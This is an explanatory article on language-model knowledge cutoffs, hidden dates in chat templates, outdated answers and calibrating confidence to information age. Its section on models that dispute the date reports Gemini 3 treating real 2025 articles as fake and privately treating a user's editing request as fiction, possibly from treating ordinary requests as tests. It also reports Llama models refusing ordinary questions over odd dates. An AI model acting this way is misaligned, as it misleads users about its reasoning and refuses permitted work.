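### What a single date leaves out

People keep writing about an event for years, so training data contains little about the last months before its cutoff. The shop announced its 14-day limit on 20 June 2026. Training data that ends on 30 June could include the new page, but it would also include more than two years of pages and forum posts that repeat the 30-day rule. A model trained on that data may well answer "30 days" in December, even though the announcement came before the cutoff.

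Some developers publish two dates for a model. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* distinguishes the end of the training data from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The page gives a reliable cutoff of February 2025 for the older model Claude Haiku 4.5, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of that model's training data.

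New collections of web text also contain a lot of old text. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) identifies two causes. Recent releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, include outdated content, and developers' filters for duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. A collection may therefore contain many copies of an old encyclopedia article, taken from sites that copied it, but only one copy of the current version.

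After pretraining a model on a very large body of text, developers often train it further on smaller, newer sets, which may cover some subjects and not others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model's official description, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025. It doesn't list the domains, so a user can't tell which date applies to a question. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which describes an earlier model, gives the same cutoff without that warning.

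Even for events long before its cutoff, a model knows some places much better than others. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events between 2015 and April 2025, taken from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 22 countries and the world. For events before 2023, which all nine models should have covered, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for nine of the countries than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. Accuracy tended to be higher for countries with larger economies, probably because more text about them is available.

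OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has a later cutoff than GPT-4o, scored 14 points higher on all the questions but only 2 points higher on those about events before 2023. The later cutoff mainly added knowledge of recent events, so someone asking about a 2019 event in a poorly covered country would have gained little from the upgrade.

### Finding the cutoff in a model's predictions

An effective cutoff is the date at which a model's tested knowledge ends. Apart from indirect clues, such as the verb tense a model uses for an event, there are two main ways to estimate it. Cheng and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

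$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Text that closely resembles the training data has a lower perplexity.

The researchers measured perplexity on dated versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The version that a model predicts best, with the lowest perplexity, indicates how old its knowledge of that subject is. Suppose a page that used to say "Customers have 30 days to return any item they buy" now says 14 days, and a model gives "30" a probability of 0.6 and "14" a probability of 0.05. If the other nine words are equally likely either way, the new sentence has a perplexity $12^{1/10}$ times as high, or about 28% higher. The model's effective cutoff for this page is therefore before the policy changed, even if the developer gives a later date.

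The method can produce a separate date for each source or subject, which is useful because a model's knowledge doesn't end at the same time for all of them. But it needs the probabilities the model assigns to words, so it works mainly on open models. It also measures how familiar the model is with certain wording, which may not match the answers it gives. A model could find the old sentence easier to predict and still answer "14 days" when a customer asks about the current policy.

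### Asking about the news, week by week

The second approach needs only the model's answers. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story, and used a language model to write about 8,400 questions from them. The researchers checked every question by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week, that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They rejected questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which a model can answer without any news from that year.

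Each model was instructed not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if necessary. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.

The researchers put the scores in date order and looked for sudden drops with an algorithm called PELT. It divides the series into periods and compares each score $y_i$ with the average for its period, $\bar{y}_j$. With the usual squared-error measure, it looks for the division that minimises

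$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\;\sum_{i \in \text{period } j}(y_i-\bar{y}_j)^2 + \beta m$$

where $m$ is the number of breaks and $\beta$ is a penalty for each one. For the scores 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, having no break costs 6, because every score is 1 away from the average of 1. A break in the middle costs only $\beta$, so the algorithm adds it if $\beta$ is below 6. The penalty stops it from treating every unlucky week as the end of a model's knowledge.

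The results for 35 models include cases where every date agrees and others where the dates differ by years:

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Date the model itself gave | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
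| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Models did not reliably report their own knowledge cutoffs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a date two years before the point at which its scores fell. Developers' stated cutoffs were closer, but this model's scores still fell ten months before the cutoff OpenAI gave.

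A break doesn't always mean the training data ended there. A model trained to decline questions about recent events will score badly on them even if its training data covered those events. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions about events after its last break in June 2024, so its knowledge may well extend closer to the January 2025 date Google gives.

Claude Sonnet 4's first break is a clearer example. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, which Pęzik and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of patchy later training. But the share of questions it declined also rose, from 29% to 47%. If a declined question scores 0, as the scoring scale implies, its average on the questions it answered stayed at about 1.75. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's average on the questions it answered fell from about 0.77 to 0.28 at its break, and it still answered 68% of the later questions.

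The number of breaks in February 2023 is also suspicious. Eleven of the 35 models, from nine companies, have a break dated 19 or 26 February, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training within the same fortnight. They may have used the same web archive, or the benchmark's questions may get harder around then. The dates of the later breaks vary much more between models and are better evidence of where each model's knowledge ends.

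Some scoring errors make a model's knowledge appear to last longer than it does. For instance, a model can correctly guess the winner of a tennis semi-final half the time. The researchers also describe a question about when the boxer George Foreman died, which was in March 2025. A model might reply that he is still alive. This is the kind of outdated answer that misleads users, but the automatic scorer can rate it highly because it sounds reasonable. Such errors seem to be rare, since one model received full marks on only 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff.

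For everyday questions, the benchmark probably gives a later knowledge cutoff than is accurate, because ten outlets on average covered each story in it, whereas a shop's new returns policy may appear on one page.

### The cutoffs of late 2026

The newest models have much later cutoffs than those in the table. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for its four current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the end of April.

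| Model | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains |

GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and the Flash models are not Google's strongest, so the table doesn't rank the companies. It includes only developers' own statements because the published LLMLagBench results predate every model in it.

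Developers have shortened the delay between the end of training data and release. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and its reliable cutoff and the end of its training data are both June 2026. If the two dates coincide, the last months of its training data are better covered than Haiku 4.5's were. But by early December, a model with a June cutoff has missed about five months of news, and that gap will grow for as long as people use it.

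### When a model knows both answers

When a model gives a wrong answer about a fact from before its cutoff, it may never have learned the newer fact, or it may have learned both versions and tends to give the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* calls the second case parametric temporal conflict and tries to measure how common it is.

The researchers took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, including heads of state and government, chief executives, company chairs and head coaches. The earlier person had to have served at least 180 days, so that text about them had time to accumulate, and the successor had to start within 60 days of their departure. The researchers ran the checks automatically and had not yet finished a human audit of 200 records.

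They tested four small open models in their base versions, before any training to act as assistants. Instead of letting a model write an answer, they compared how likely it found each of the two names. The score of a name $a$ after a question $x$ is the average log-probability of its $n$ tokens:

$$s(a, x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Averaging prevents long names from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. Each model scored both names after a plain question ("Who is the CEO of...?") and after a dated one ("As of 2021, who was the CEO of...?"), with a date from the newer person's time in office. A conflict is a case where the older name scores higher after the plain question and the newer name scores higher after the dated one.

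The researchers also filtered out facts that the model probably hadn't learned. The newer name had to score at least −3 after the dated question, which means an average probability of about 5% per token. Suppose the plain question about returns gives "30 days" a score of −1 and "14 days" −2, while the dated question gives them −2 and −1. This is a conflict, and "14 days" passes the filter. If the dated scores were −6 and −5, "14 days" would still score higher but would fail the filter, because both probabilities would be so low that the difference would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

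| Model | Older name preferred, all records | Records passing the filter | Conflicts among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

The conflict rates depend on how strict the filter is. Llama's ranged from 8.7% with a looser filter to 13.9% with a stricter one. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same, but they differ in training data and cutoff as well as size, so the ranking doesn't show that larger models have more conflicts.

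The rates are also a poor guide to how often users get outdated answers. The benchmark contains only facts that changed, and many concern coaches and chairs whom few people ask about. Conflicts were more common for famous offices: before filtering, Llama had a conflict in 23.5% of head-of-state changes, compared with 7.3% of all records. A model can have a conflict only if its training data covered both people, which is more likely for presidents than for chairs of small companies.

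The "newer" name isn't necessarily the current one, either. One accepted change is from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as president of France in 2012. Hollande left office in 2017, so a model that prefers his name after the plain question "Who is the head of state of France?" is less outdated but still wrong.

### What a date in the question can fix

The researchers then reworded the questions in the conflict cases in two ways. One version put the year first ("In 2021: ..."), and the other asked for "the current, most up-to-date fact" without naming a year.

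| Model | Conflict cases | Newer name wins with a year | Newer name wins with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 101 | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 248 | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 481 | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 | 81% | 19% |

Naming a year worked much better than asking for current information. The model can connect a specific year with text in its training data, while "current" could refer to the time a page was written.

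The 61% to 81% is less impressive than it looks, because a case counted as a conflict only if the model had already given the newer name in answer to a dated question. The original wording would score 100% on these cases by definition. The figures therefore measure how often the model still gave the newer name when the question was reworded, and in 19% to 39% of cases it did not.

They also leave out most of the outdated preferences. Llama preferred the older name in about 4,700 of the 8,746 records, and adding a year corrected about 480 conflict cases, roughly a tenth of the 4,700. For the smallest Qwen model, the share was about 1%. In most of the other records, the model still preferred the older name when given a date, or the newer name was too unlikely to pass the filter.

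Adding a date to the question can also make answers worse. Across all records, it changed Llama's preference from the older name to the newer one in 7.3% of cases. But the newer name's share rose by only 4.5 percentage points, from 46.0% to 50.5%, so the preference must have changed from the newer name to the older one in about 2.8% of cases. Many of these were probably near-ties between two names the model had barely learned.

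When the models wrote their own answers, none of the methods reliably produced the newer name. This may be due more to the base models' lack of assistant training than to missing knowledge, since they often continued a question with a definition or other irrelevant text. In this study, "recovered" therefore means that a model gave a higher score to one of two supplied names, which is an easier test than answering a user's question.

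Experiments on the models' internal states support the idea that both facts are present. Using the same activation patching as the work on outdated documents, the researchers copied the internal state at the last word of the dated question into the run with the undated question. At the most effective layer, this switched the preference to the newer name in 72% to 85% of conflict cases. Adding the average difference between the dated and undated states switched 29% to 62% of cases, but a random change of the same size switched 18% to 31%, so some preferences were weak enough that almost any disturbance could reverse them.

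None of this helps a system that can't tell which questions have a conflict. The researchers trained a detector on the models' internal states and tested it on countries and organisations it had not seen. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random conflict above a random case without one, was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. When they used it to decide which answers to correct, it led to corrections in only 3% to 8% of conflict cases.

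The models had conflicts about different people, so a fixed list of difficult facts wouldn't solve this. Of the 1,287 records that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. Llama and Mistral shared 193, while the two Qwen models shared only 38, even though those two had the same training data. A developer who changes models would therefore need to test the facts again.

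### When retrieval is necessary

If a fact changed after the model's cutoff, no wording of the question can get the new fact from the model, so the system has to search. An outdated search result can then lead the model to give an old answer instead of "I don't know", as happened in HoH, but it can't replace a correct answer because the model didn't have one.

For a question about the past, a precise date may be enough. If the user wants the 2021 answer, "Who ran the company in 2021?" is better than "Who runs the company?", and the model's training data probably includes plenty about it. Adding the year is easy and fairly safe. In the conflict study, adding it left 93% to 98% of the models' preferences unchanged on a separate set of records without a conflict.

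Most questions are about the present, where naming a date is less certain to help. Each date in the study was a year when the newer person held the post, selected using the known answer. A user in December 2026 would write "as of December 2026", a date about which the model's training data contains almost nothing, and the study didn't test whether this works as well. A system could ask the model with and without a date and search if the answers differ, but a model that never learned the newer fact would give the same outdated answer both times.

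Since a system can't reliably detect conflicts, it is safer to decide whether to search by asking if the fact could have changed. The wording of a question is a poor guide to this. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The question sounded medical, and nothing in it suggested that the answer depended on the year. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and didn't mention that the EU had adopted this level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's measured cutoff.

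## How a model works out today's date

A model needs today's date as well as a document's date to judge how old the document is. If it has both of the shop's returns pages in its prompt but not today's date, it can't tell whether the new rule has started. A language model has no clock, and its weights are the same every day, so the date has to come from the prompt or from a tool such as web search. Otherwise, the model can only guess from its training data. That guess will usually be too early, because people start using a model after its training ends and often keep using it for a year or more.

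### Dates the developer doesn't see

Many chat systems automatically add the date to the text a model reads. Some do this with a chat template, which is code supplied with the model that joins the system prompt and the messages into one text. The system prompt is the text that comes before the user's first message. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examines the templates of six open models from Meta, Hugging Face, IBM, Mistral and OpenAI. All six insert a date, and five take it from the computer's clock each time someone sends a request.

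The exception is Llama 3.1, whose template inserts 26 July 2024 unless the developer supplies another date. If the shop ran Llama 3.1 with this default, the assistant could still answer "30 days" on 10 July 2026, because the start of the new rule would seem almost two years away. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 3.1 among the models that insert the current date, but Zahran and colleagues describe the template in more detail. They also found the date 26 July 2024 in saved prompts from a public leaderboard's test of Llama 3.2 on 27 September 2024.

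A developer can also remove the date by accident. The templates for IBM's Granite and Mistral's model put the date in a default system prompt, which the developer's own prompt replaces. If the shop used "You are a helpful returns assistant" as its system prompt, the model would no longer be given the date.

Companies that run models for other developers sometimes add the date on their own servers. Qwen3's template doesn't include the date, but the model answered correctly when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for it through the service OpenRouter. The system prompt was empty and the model had no internet access, so the provider must have inserted the date. GPT-5.1 also gave the right date when the researchers hadn't supplied it.

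### The year a model states and the year it implies

A model that can repeat the date in its prompt may still write as if it were an earlier year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University compared the year a model states when asked with the year its verb tenses imply.

To find the implied year, the researchers gave a model the unfinished sentence "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities of the next word. A model that treats 1960 as past will favour "was" or "were". They repeated this for other years and took the implied year to be the first year $y$ for which

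$$p_y(\text{was}) + p_y(\text{were}) < p_y(\text{is}) + p_y(\text{are}) + p_y(\text{will})$$

Anyone can repeat the test with an open model and software that displays next-word probabilities. With these invented figures, for example, the implied year would be 2023:

| Unfinished sentence | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| In 2022 there | 0.68 | 0.26 |
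| In 2023 there | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| In 2024 there | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The rows don't add up to 1 because other words can follow, but on average the five verbs accounted for more than 90% of the probability in every model in the main comparison. Present and future count together because "is" can also describe the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

That comparison covered 13 base models, which have had no training as assistants. The implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. It was exact for four models, early for eight and late for one. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years, though they designed it to date a model's knowledge of particular sources rather than the end of its training data.

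The implied year seems to come fairly directly from the text a model learns from. OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, learned first from a large collection of web text and then from a smaller, curated one. Between the two stages, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter version and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers also counted which tenses followed "In [year] there" in the training text, and found that the changeover moved from 2020 to 2024.

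To find the year a model states, the researchers asked it for the current year in ten ways (for example, "As of today, what is the year?") and averaged the answers. The small OLMo 2 base model gave scattered answers that averaged 2011. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, it answered 2023 every time. Adding 200 to every year in those examples changed its answer to 2223.

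A model's factual answers can lag behind both years. The researchers also asked OLMo 2 for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the most recent host city of the Summer Olympics. The base versions' verb tenses implied that the year was 2023 or 2024, but for 81% of prompts they gave an answer that was already out of date when their training data ended. They gave the answer that was current at that point for only 4%.

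### Changing one year but not the other

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years to a chosen target. Their simplest method was the system prompt "The current year is [target year]". They tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250 on a version of the small OLMo 2 model that they had fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt. The model stated the target year in 94.6% of cases but implied it in only 1.7%. Without that fine-tuning, it stated the target year in 50.7% of cases.

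The 1.7% is about 6 of the 351 target years, most of which no real system would use. The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all the successes must be among those 12 target years. The system prompt therefore worked about half the time for years close to the model's own.

The second method was to fine-tune the model on examples with every year shifted by a fixed amount. The third was weight editing, which changes a small part of the model's parameters directly to replace one association with another. The researchers made separate edits for the stated year and the implied year. Each cell below gives the stated year, then the implied year:

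| Target | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit for stated year | Edit for implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

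Fine-tuning moved the stated year to within a year of all eight targets, but the implied year matched the target only for 2029. A single weight edit could move either year, but not both. The edit for the implied year brought it within six years of every target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. The study doesn't report applying both edits to the same model, which might have moved both years.

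The two years don't change together, possibly because the model computes them differently. In the larger OLMo 2, the researchers could switch the verb tense by changing the model's internal state along a single direction at the position of the year. They found no similarly consistent location for the stated year.

The system prompt worked better on some larger models, but the results did not clearly follow model size. With Qwen 3.5 27B, the stated year was correct in every case and the implied year in 53.3%. The figures were 100% and 1.1% with Qwen 3.5 9B, and only 29.6% and 25.6% with Gemma 3 27B.

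None of this shows that the implied year causes outdated answers. The researchers measured which verb follows "there", but did not test whether changing the implied year changes a model's answer about a president or a returns policy. The large models in *Stale-Document Poisoning* nearly always rejected an expired document when the prompt stated its end date, which is some evidence against a strong link. A date in the prompt can therefore guide how a model uses a document, whatever year the model's verb tenses imply. A direct test would edit only the implied year and then ask the model about facts that have changed.

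### What a hidden date does to test scores

A hidden date also affects answers unrelated to time. Zahran and colleagues gave their six models questions from four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, and changed only the date in the system prompt. When the date stayed the same, the models reproduced every answer exactly, so the date must have caused any difference.

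A median of 6.6% of answers changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, between two dates from 2024 to 2026. The overall score moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points because the changes mostly cancelled out. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of the results, about as many as changing how many questions were processed at once. For example, Llama 3.2 3B solved a small algebra problem correctly with the date set to 12 February 2025 but made an arithmetic mistake with it set to 10 February.

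Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models on six datasets with every date in 2024. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 14 on mathematics and 7 on programming. Changing the date from 26 to 27 June swapped the ranking of the top two models on a well-known knowledge test.

These are gaps between the highest and lowest scores in several hundred runs, so they are larger than the day-to-day differences a tester would typically see. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the knowledge test typically varied by about half a point. The mathematics figures also probably come from a small sample. For eight of the nine models, the gap is a whole multiple of 1/132, which suggests that the researchers used about a tenth of the dataset's 1,319 questions. If so, the 14-point gap amounts to about 19 questions.

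The date acted as a small random disturbance, and the models were not reasoning about it. No date was consistently better across models or datasets, and most of the answers that changed were ones the models had given with low confidence. Rewording the system prompt affected accuracy about as much, but the date changes by itself every day.

Very few evaluations control for the date in the prompt. None of the 11 widely used evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes it by default. They also checked 16 papers from major conferences that used models that insert the current date. None stated which date the prompts contained, though 13 gave the type of graphics processor. The released code for three of the papers could set a fixed date, but none of those papers mentioned it.

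A hidden date is a more serious problem in tests of outdated information because it can change the right answer. For example, a question about the shop's returns limit would have different right answers in June and July. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date and reporting it, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove it from the template where possible. Either approach works for an algebra test, but an assistant that answers customers needs the real date.

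### Models that dispute the date

Some models don't accept a date given in the prompt. The best-known case comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025), a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, includes Karpathy's own account. The model would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it articles and images from that year, it argued that they were fake and cited details as supposed proof. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

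BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* attributes the episode to training data that ended in 2024 and to the missing search tool. But Karpathy also suspected that this was an earlier version of the model "with a stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, the model was partly following its instructions, and the case is more like Llama 3.1 using its default date than a model ignoring the real date.

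Other cases are clearer because the model had the right date. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes asking Gemini 3 to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the summary of its reasoning, the model treated that date as an imagined future, doubted that GPT-5 existed and decided to edit the newsletter as fiction. According to Mowshowitz's review, the suggestions it returned contained no sign of this.

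The problem continued for at least three months. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives several examples from February 2026, when the model had both the date and working search. When asked who led the US Department of War, it found news from 2026 and flagged it as possible "alternate reality or satire" before giving the correct name. Web search had resolved the problem in Karpathy's case, but here the model treated the search results as doubtful too. It still reached a reasonable answer nearly every time, though it took extra time and text to do so.

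An earlier model made a similar mistake with a user's files. The developer forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* describes how the model attributed dates from 2025 to a faulty system clock. When the developer questioned this, the model apologised but repeated the error in its apology, describing 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

These are individual reports about older Gemini models, so they can't show how common the behaviour is or whether current models share it. As in the Stanford results, a model could repeat the date while reasoning as if it were earlier, but nobody has tested whether the cause is the same. Blair suspects instead that Google trained Gemini 3 on so many tests that it came to treat ordinary requests as tests too.

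Some scepticism about dates is reasonable, since a clock can be wrong and a user can lie. Zahran and colleagues used an automated search to find dates that disrupted their models. The years 1963 and 3846 made the two Llama models refuse many ordinary questions, often because the year didn't fit their stated knowledge cutoff. But 1 January 1970, which a computer may report when its clock has failed, affected scores on the four tests no more than a random date did, so an operator can't rely on a model to detect a broken clock.

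### The wrong year in a search query

A wrong date can do the most damage before the model reads any documents, because many assistants write their own search queries. Suppose that on 10 July 2026 a customer asks the shop's assistant about returns, and the model assumes it is still 2024. It searches for "returns policy 2024" to get up-to-date results. The old page, dated March 2024, contains "2024", while the new page from June 2026 does not, so adding the year makes the outdated page more likely to rank first.

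A date filter would be worse. If the model limits the search to the past year and counts back from July 2024, the search will exclude the new policy. The results will contain only pages that fit the model's assumption, so reading them can't correct it. A plain query such as "returns policy" could still find the new page.

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes the closest documented case to a model searching with an outdated year. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered that the question might call for predictions and searched for scheduled events, which are unlikely to be surprising. This is one example, and Gemini mistook the present for the future rather than typing an old year into the query. No one has yet measured how often assistants search with an old year.

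Operators can prevent part of the problem by having ordinary code, which can read the server's clock, fill in the dates for filters and phrases such as "this year". They can also log the model's queries to help spot cases where it had the wrong year. For example, a search for "returns policy 2024" in July 2026 suggests this mistake, which nobody could detect from an answer of "30 days" alone.

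## Matching confidence to the age of information

A system that has today's date and a document's date can calculate how old the document's information is. It then has to determine how much that age should lower its confidence.

### How an average hides outdated answers

Let $C$ be the confidence a system states. The system is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = c) = c$$

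Temporal calibration adds the age of the information, $A$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = c,\; A = a) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and } a$$

Among answers given with 90% confidence, 90% must be right when the information is a day old, and 90% must also be right when it is three years old. A system can meet the ordinary condition and fail this one, because too little confidence in some answers cancels out too much in others. The same thing happens with different kinds of fact. Suppose a system always says that it is 90% sure:

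| Questions | Share of traffic | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable facts | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Fast-changing facts | 20% | 90% | 62% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The overall figure is exactly right (0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%), yet more than a third of the answers about fast-changing facts are wrong. The most common measure of calibration doesn't detect this. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups $B_m$ by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

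$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here the system reports 90% confidence for every answer, which matches its overall accuracy, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Measuring the two kinds of question separately gives gaps of 7 and 28 percentage points, with a weighted average of 11.2. If the system reported 97% confidence for one kind and 62% for the other, it would get no more answers right, but its users would know which ones to check.

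Sorting by age alone can also hide errors. If the system answers both kinds of question from year-old pages, the gaps cancel out within that age group too. A good test therefore also has to sort questions by how quickly the facts change, which requires many more questions.

### The chance that a fact still holds

The simplest model assumes that a fact changes at a constant rate of $\lambda$ times a year, as Cho and Garcia-Molina assumed for web pages. The chance that it still holds after $a$ years is then

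$$S(a) = e^{-\lambda a}$$

For a fact that changes once a year on average and a source that is six months old, this is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. Other cases vary widely:

| Average time between changes | Source 1 month old | 6 months old | 2 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 37% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 1 year | 92% | 61% | 14% |
| 10 years | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A system should measure the age of information from the last time somebody confirmed it. If a shop's staff confirmed last week that a page from 2024 was still correct, the information on that page is a week old.

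The system may also have misread the source. If it reads a source correctly with probability $r$, and misreading is independent of the source's age, the chance of a correct answer is about $r\,e^{-\lambda a}$. With $r = 0.95$, the 61% falls to 58%. A system that states 95% confidence in this case has accounted for misreading but not for the age of the page.

People often act on an answer some time after they get it. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, therefore split the age into the time before the decision and the time between the decision and the action:

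$$P(\text{still holds}) = e^{-\lambda \Delta_{\text{fresh}}}\; e^{-\lambda \Delta_{\text{act}}}$$

Better search can shorten only $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$. Even if a traveller has perfect information today, a fact that changes once a year has at most a 78% chance of still being true in three months.

Merimi and colleagues tested this limit with simulated decisions, such as choosing a restaurant for the evening. In one set of 75 decisions, the system had perfect evidence at the start but received no later news. It kept its original choice whenever no news arrived, so its accuracy necessarily equalled the share of choices that should have stood, which was 36%. When models did receive news that overturned a decision, they changed it in 91% to 100% of cases. An agent that keeps checking until the last moment can therefore do better than the limit.

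### Facts that change on set dates

A constant rate works badly for facts that change on a schedule. Suppose a British tax allowance can change only when the tax year starts on 6 April, and does so in two years out of three. The formula with $\lambda = 2/3$ then gets both of these cases wrong:

| Page last checked | Question asked | Constant rate | True chance that it still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
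| 30 March | 13 April, two weeks later | 97% | 33% |
| 10 April | 10 March, eleven months later | 54% | Almost 100% |

The two-week-old page is far less reliable than the eleven-month-old one. A better method multiplies confidence by $1-p$ for each scheduled date that has passed since the last check, where $p$ is the chance of a change on that date. Once the shop has announced its new rule for 1 July, $p$ for that date is 1, so confidence in "30 days" should drop from nearly 100% to 0 when that date arrives.

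The rate can also depend on how long a value has already lasted. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, measured how long recorded values survived in 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records, and fitted a Weibull curve:

$$S(a) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a}{\tau}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ sets the typical lifetime. If $\kappa$ is 1, the rate of change is constant, and if it is below 1, values become less likely to change the longer they have lasted. $\kappa$ was below 1 for every group of facts except chemotherapy drugs. For example, with $\tau$ at one year and $\kappa$ at 0.5, a value that has lasted four years has a 79% chance of lasting another year, compared with 37% at a constant rate.

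Part of this pattern may arise from mixing volatile and stable facts. The volatile ones change early, so the remaining ones seem to grow more durable even if each fact's chance of changing stays constant. The result also applies only to values known to have survived, so an old page that nobody has checked doesn't become more reliable with age.

Some systems nevertheless use one rate for everything. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for long-running agents, by default halves its confidence in each stored fact every 30 days. After 90 days, confidence in a fact stored at 95% falls to 12%, whether the fact is a delivery time or a penicillin allergy. In Karhade's tests, ranking facts with a single decay rate did 18 times worse than ignoring their age.

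Separate rates for different kinds of fact are better, but only if they measure how often the facts change. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates half-lives for several classes of question, including 3 hours for live scores and prices, 16 days for company facts and policies, and 22 days for "timeless" facts such as historical ones. If the 22-day figure described the facts, only about one historical fact in 100,000 would still be true after a year. It describes how often web pages change, so it is useful for deciding when to fetch a page again, but using it to set confidence would make answers about history far too uncertain.

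### Lowering confidence one fact at a time

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small model to predict how long a fact will last. They then multiplied a system's confidence $c$ by the predicted chance that the fact's duration $d$ is at least as long as the time $m$ since the system's training:

$$c_m = c \cdot P(d \ge m)$$

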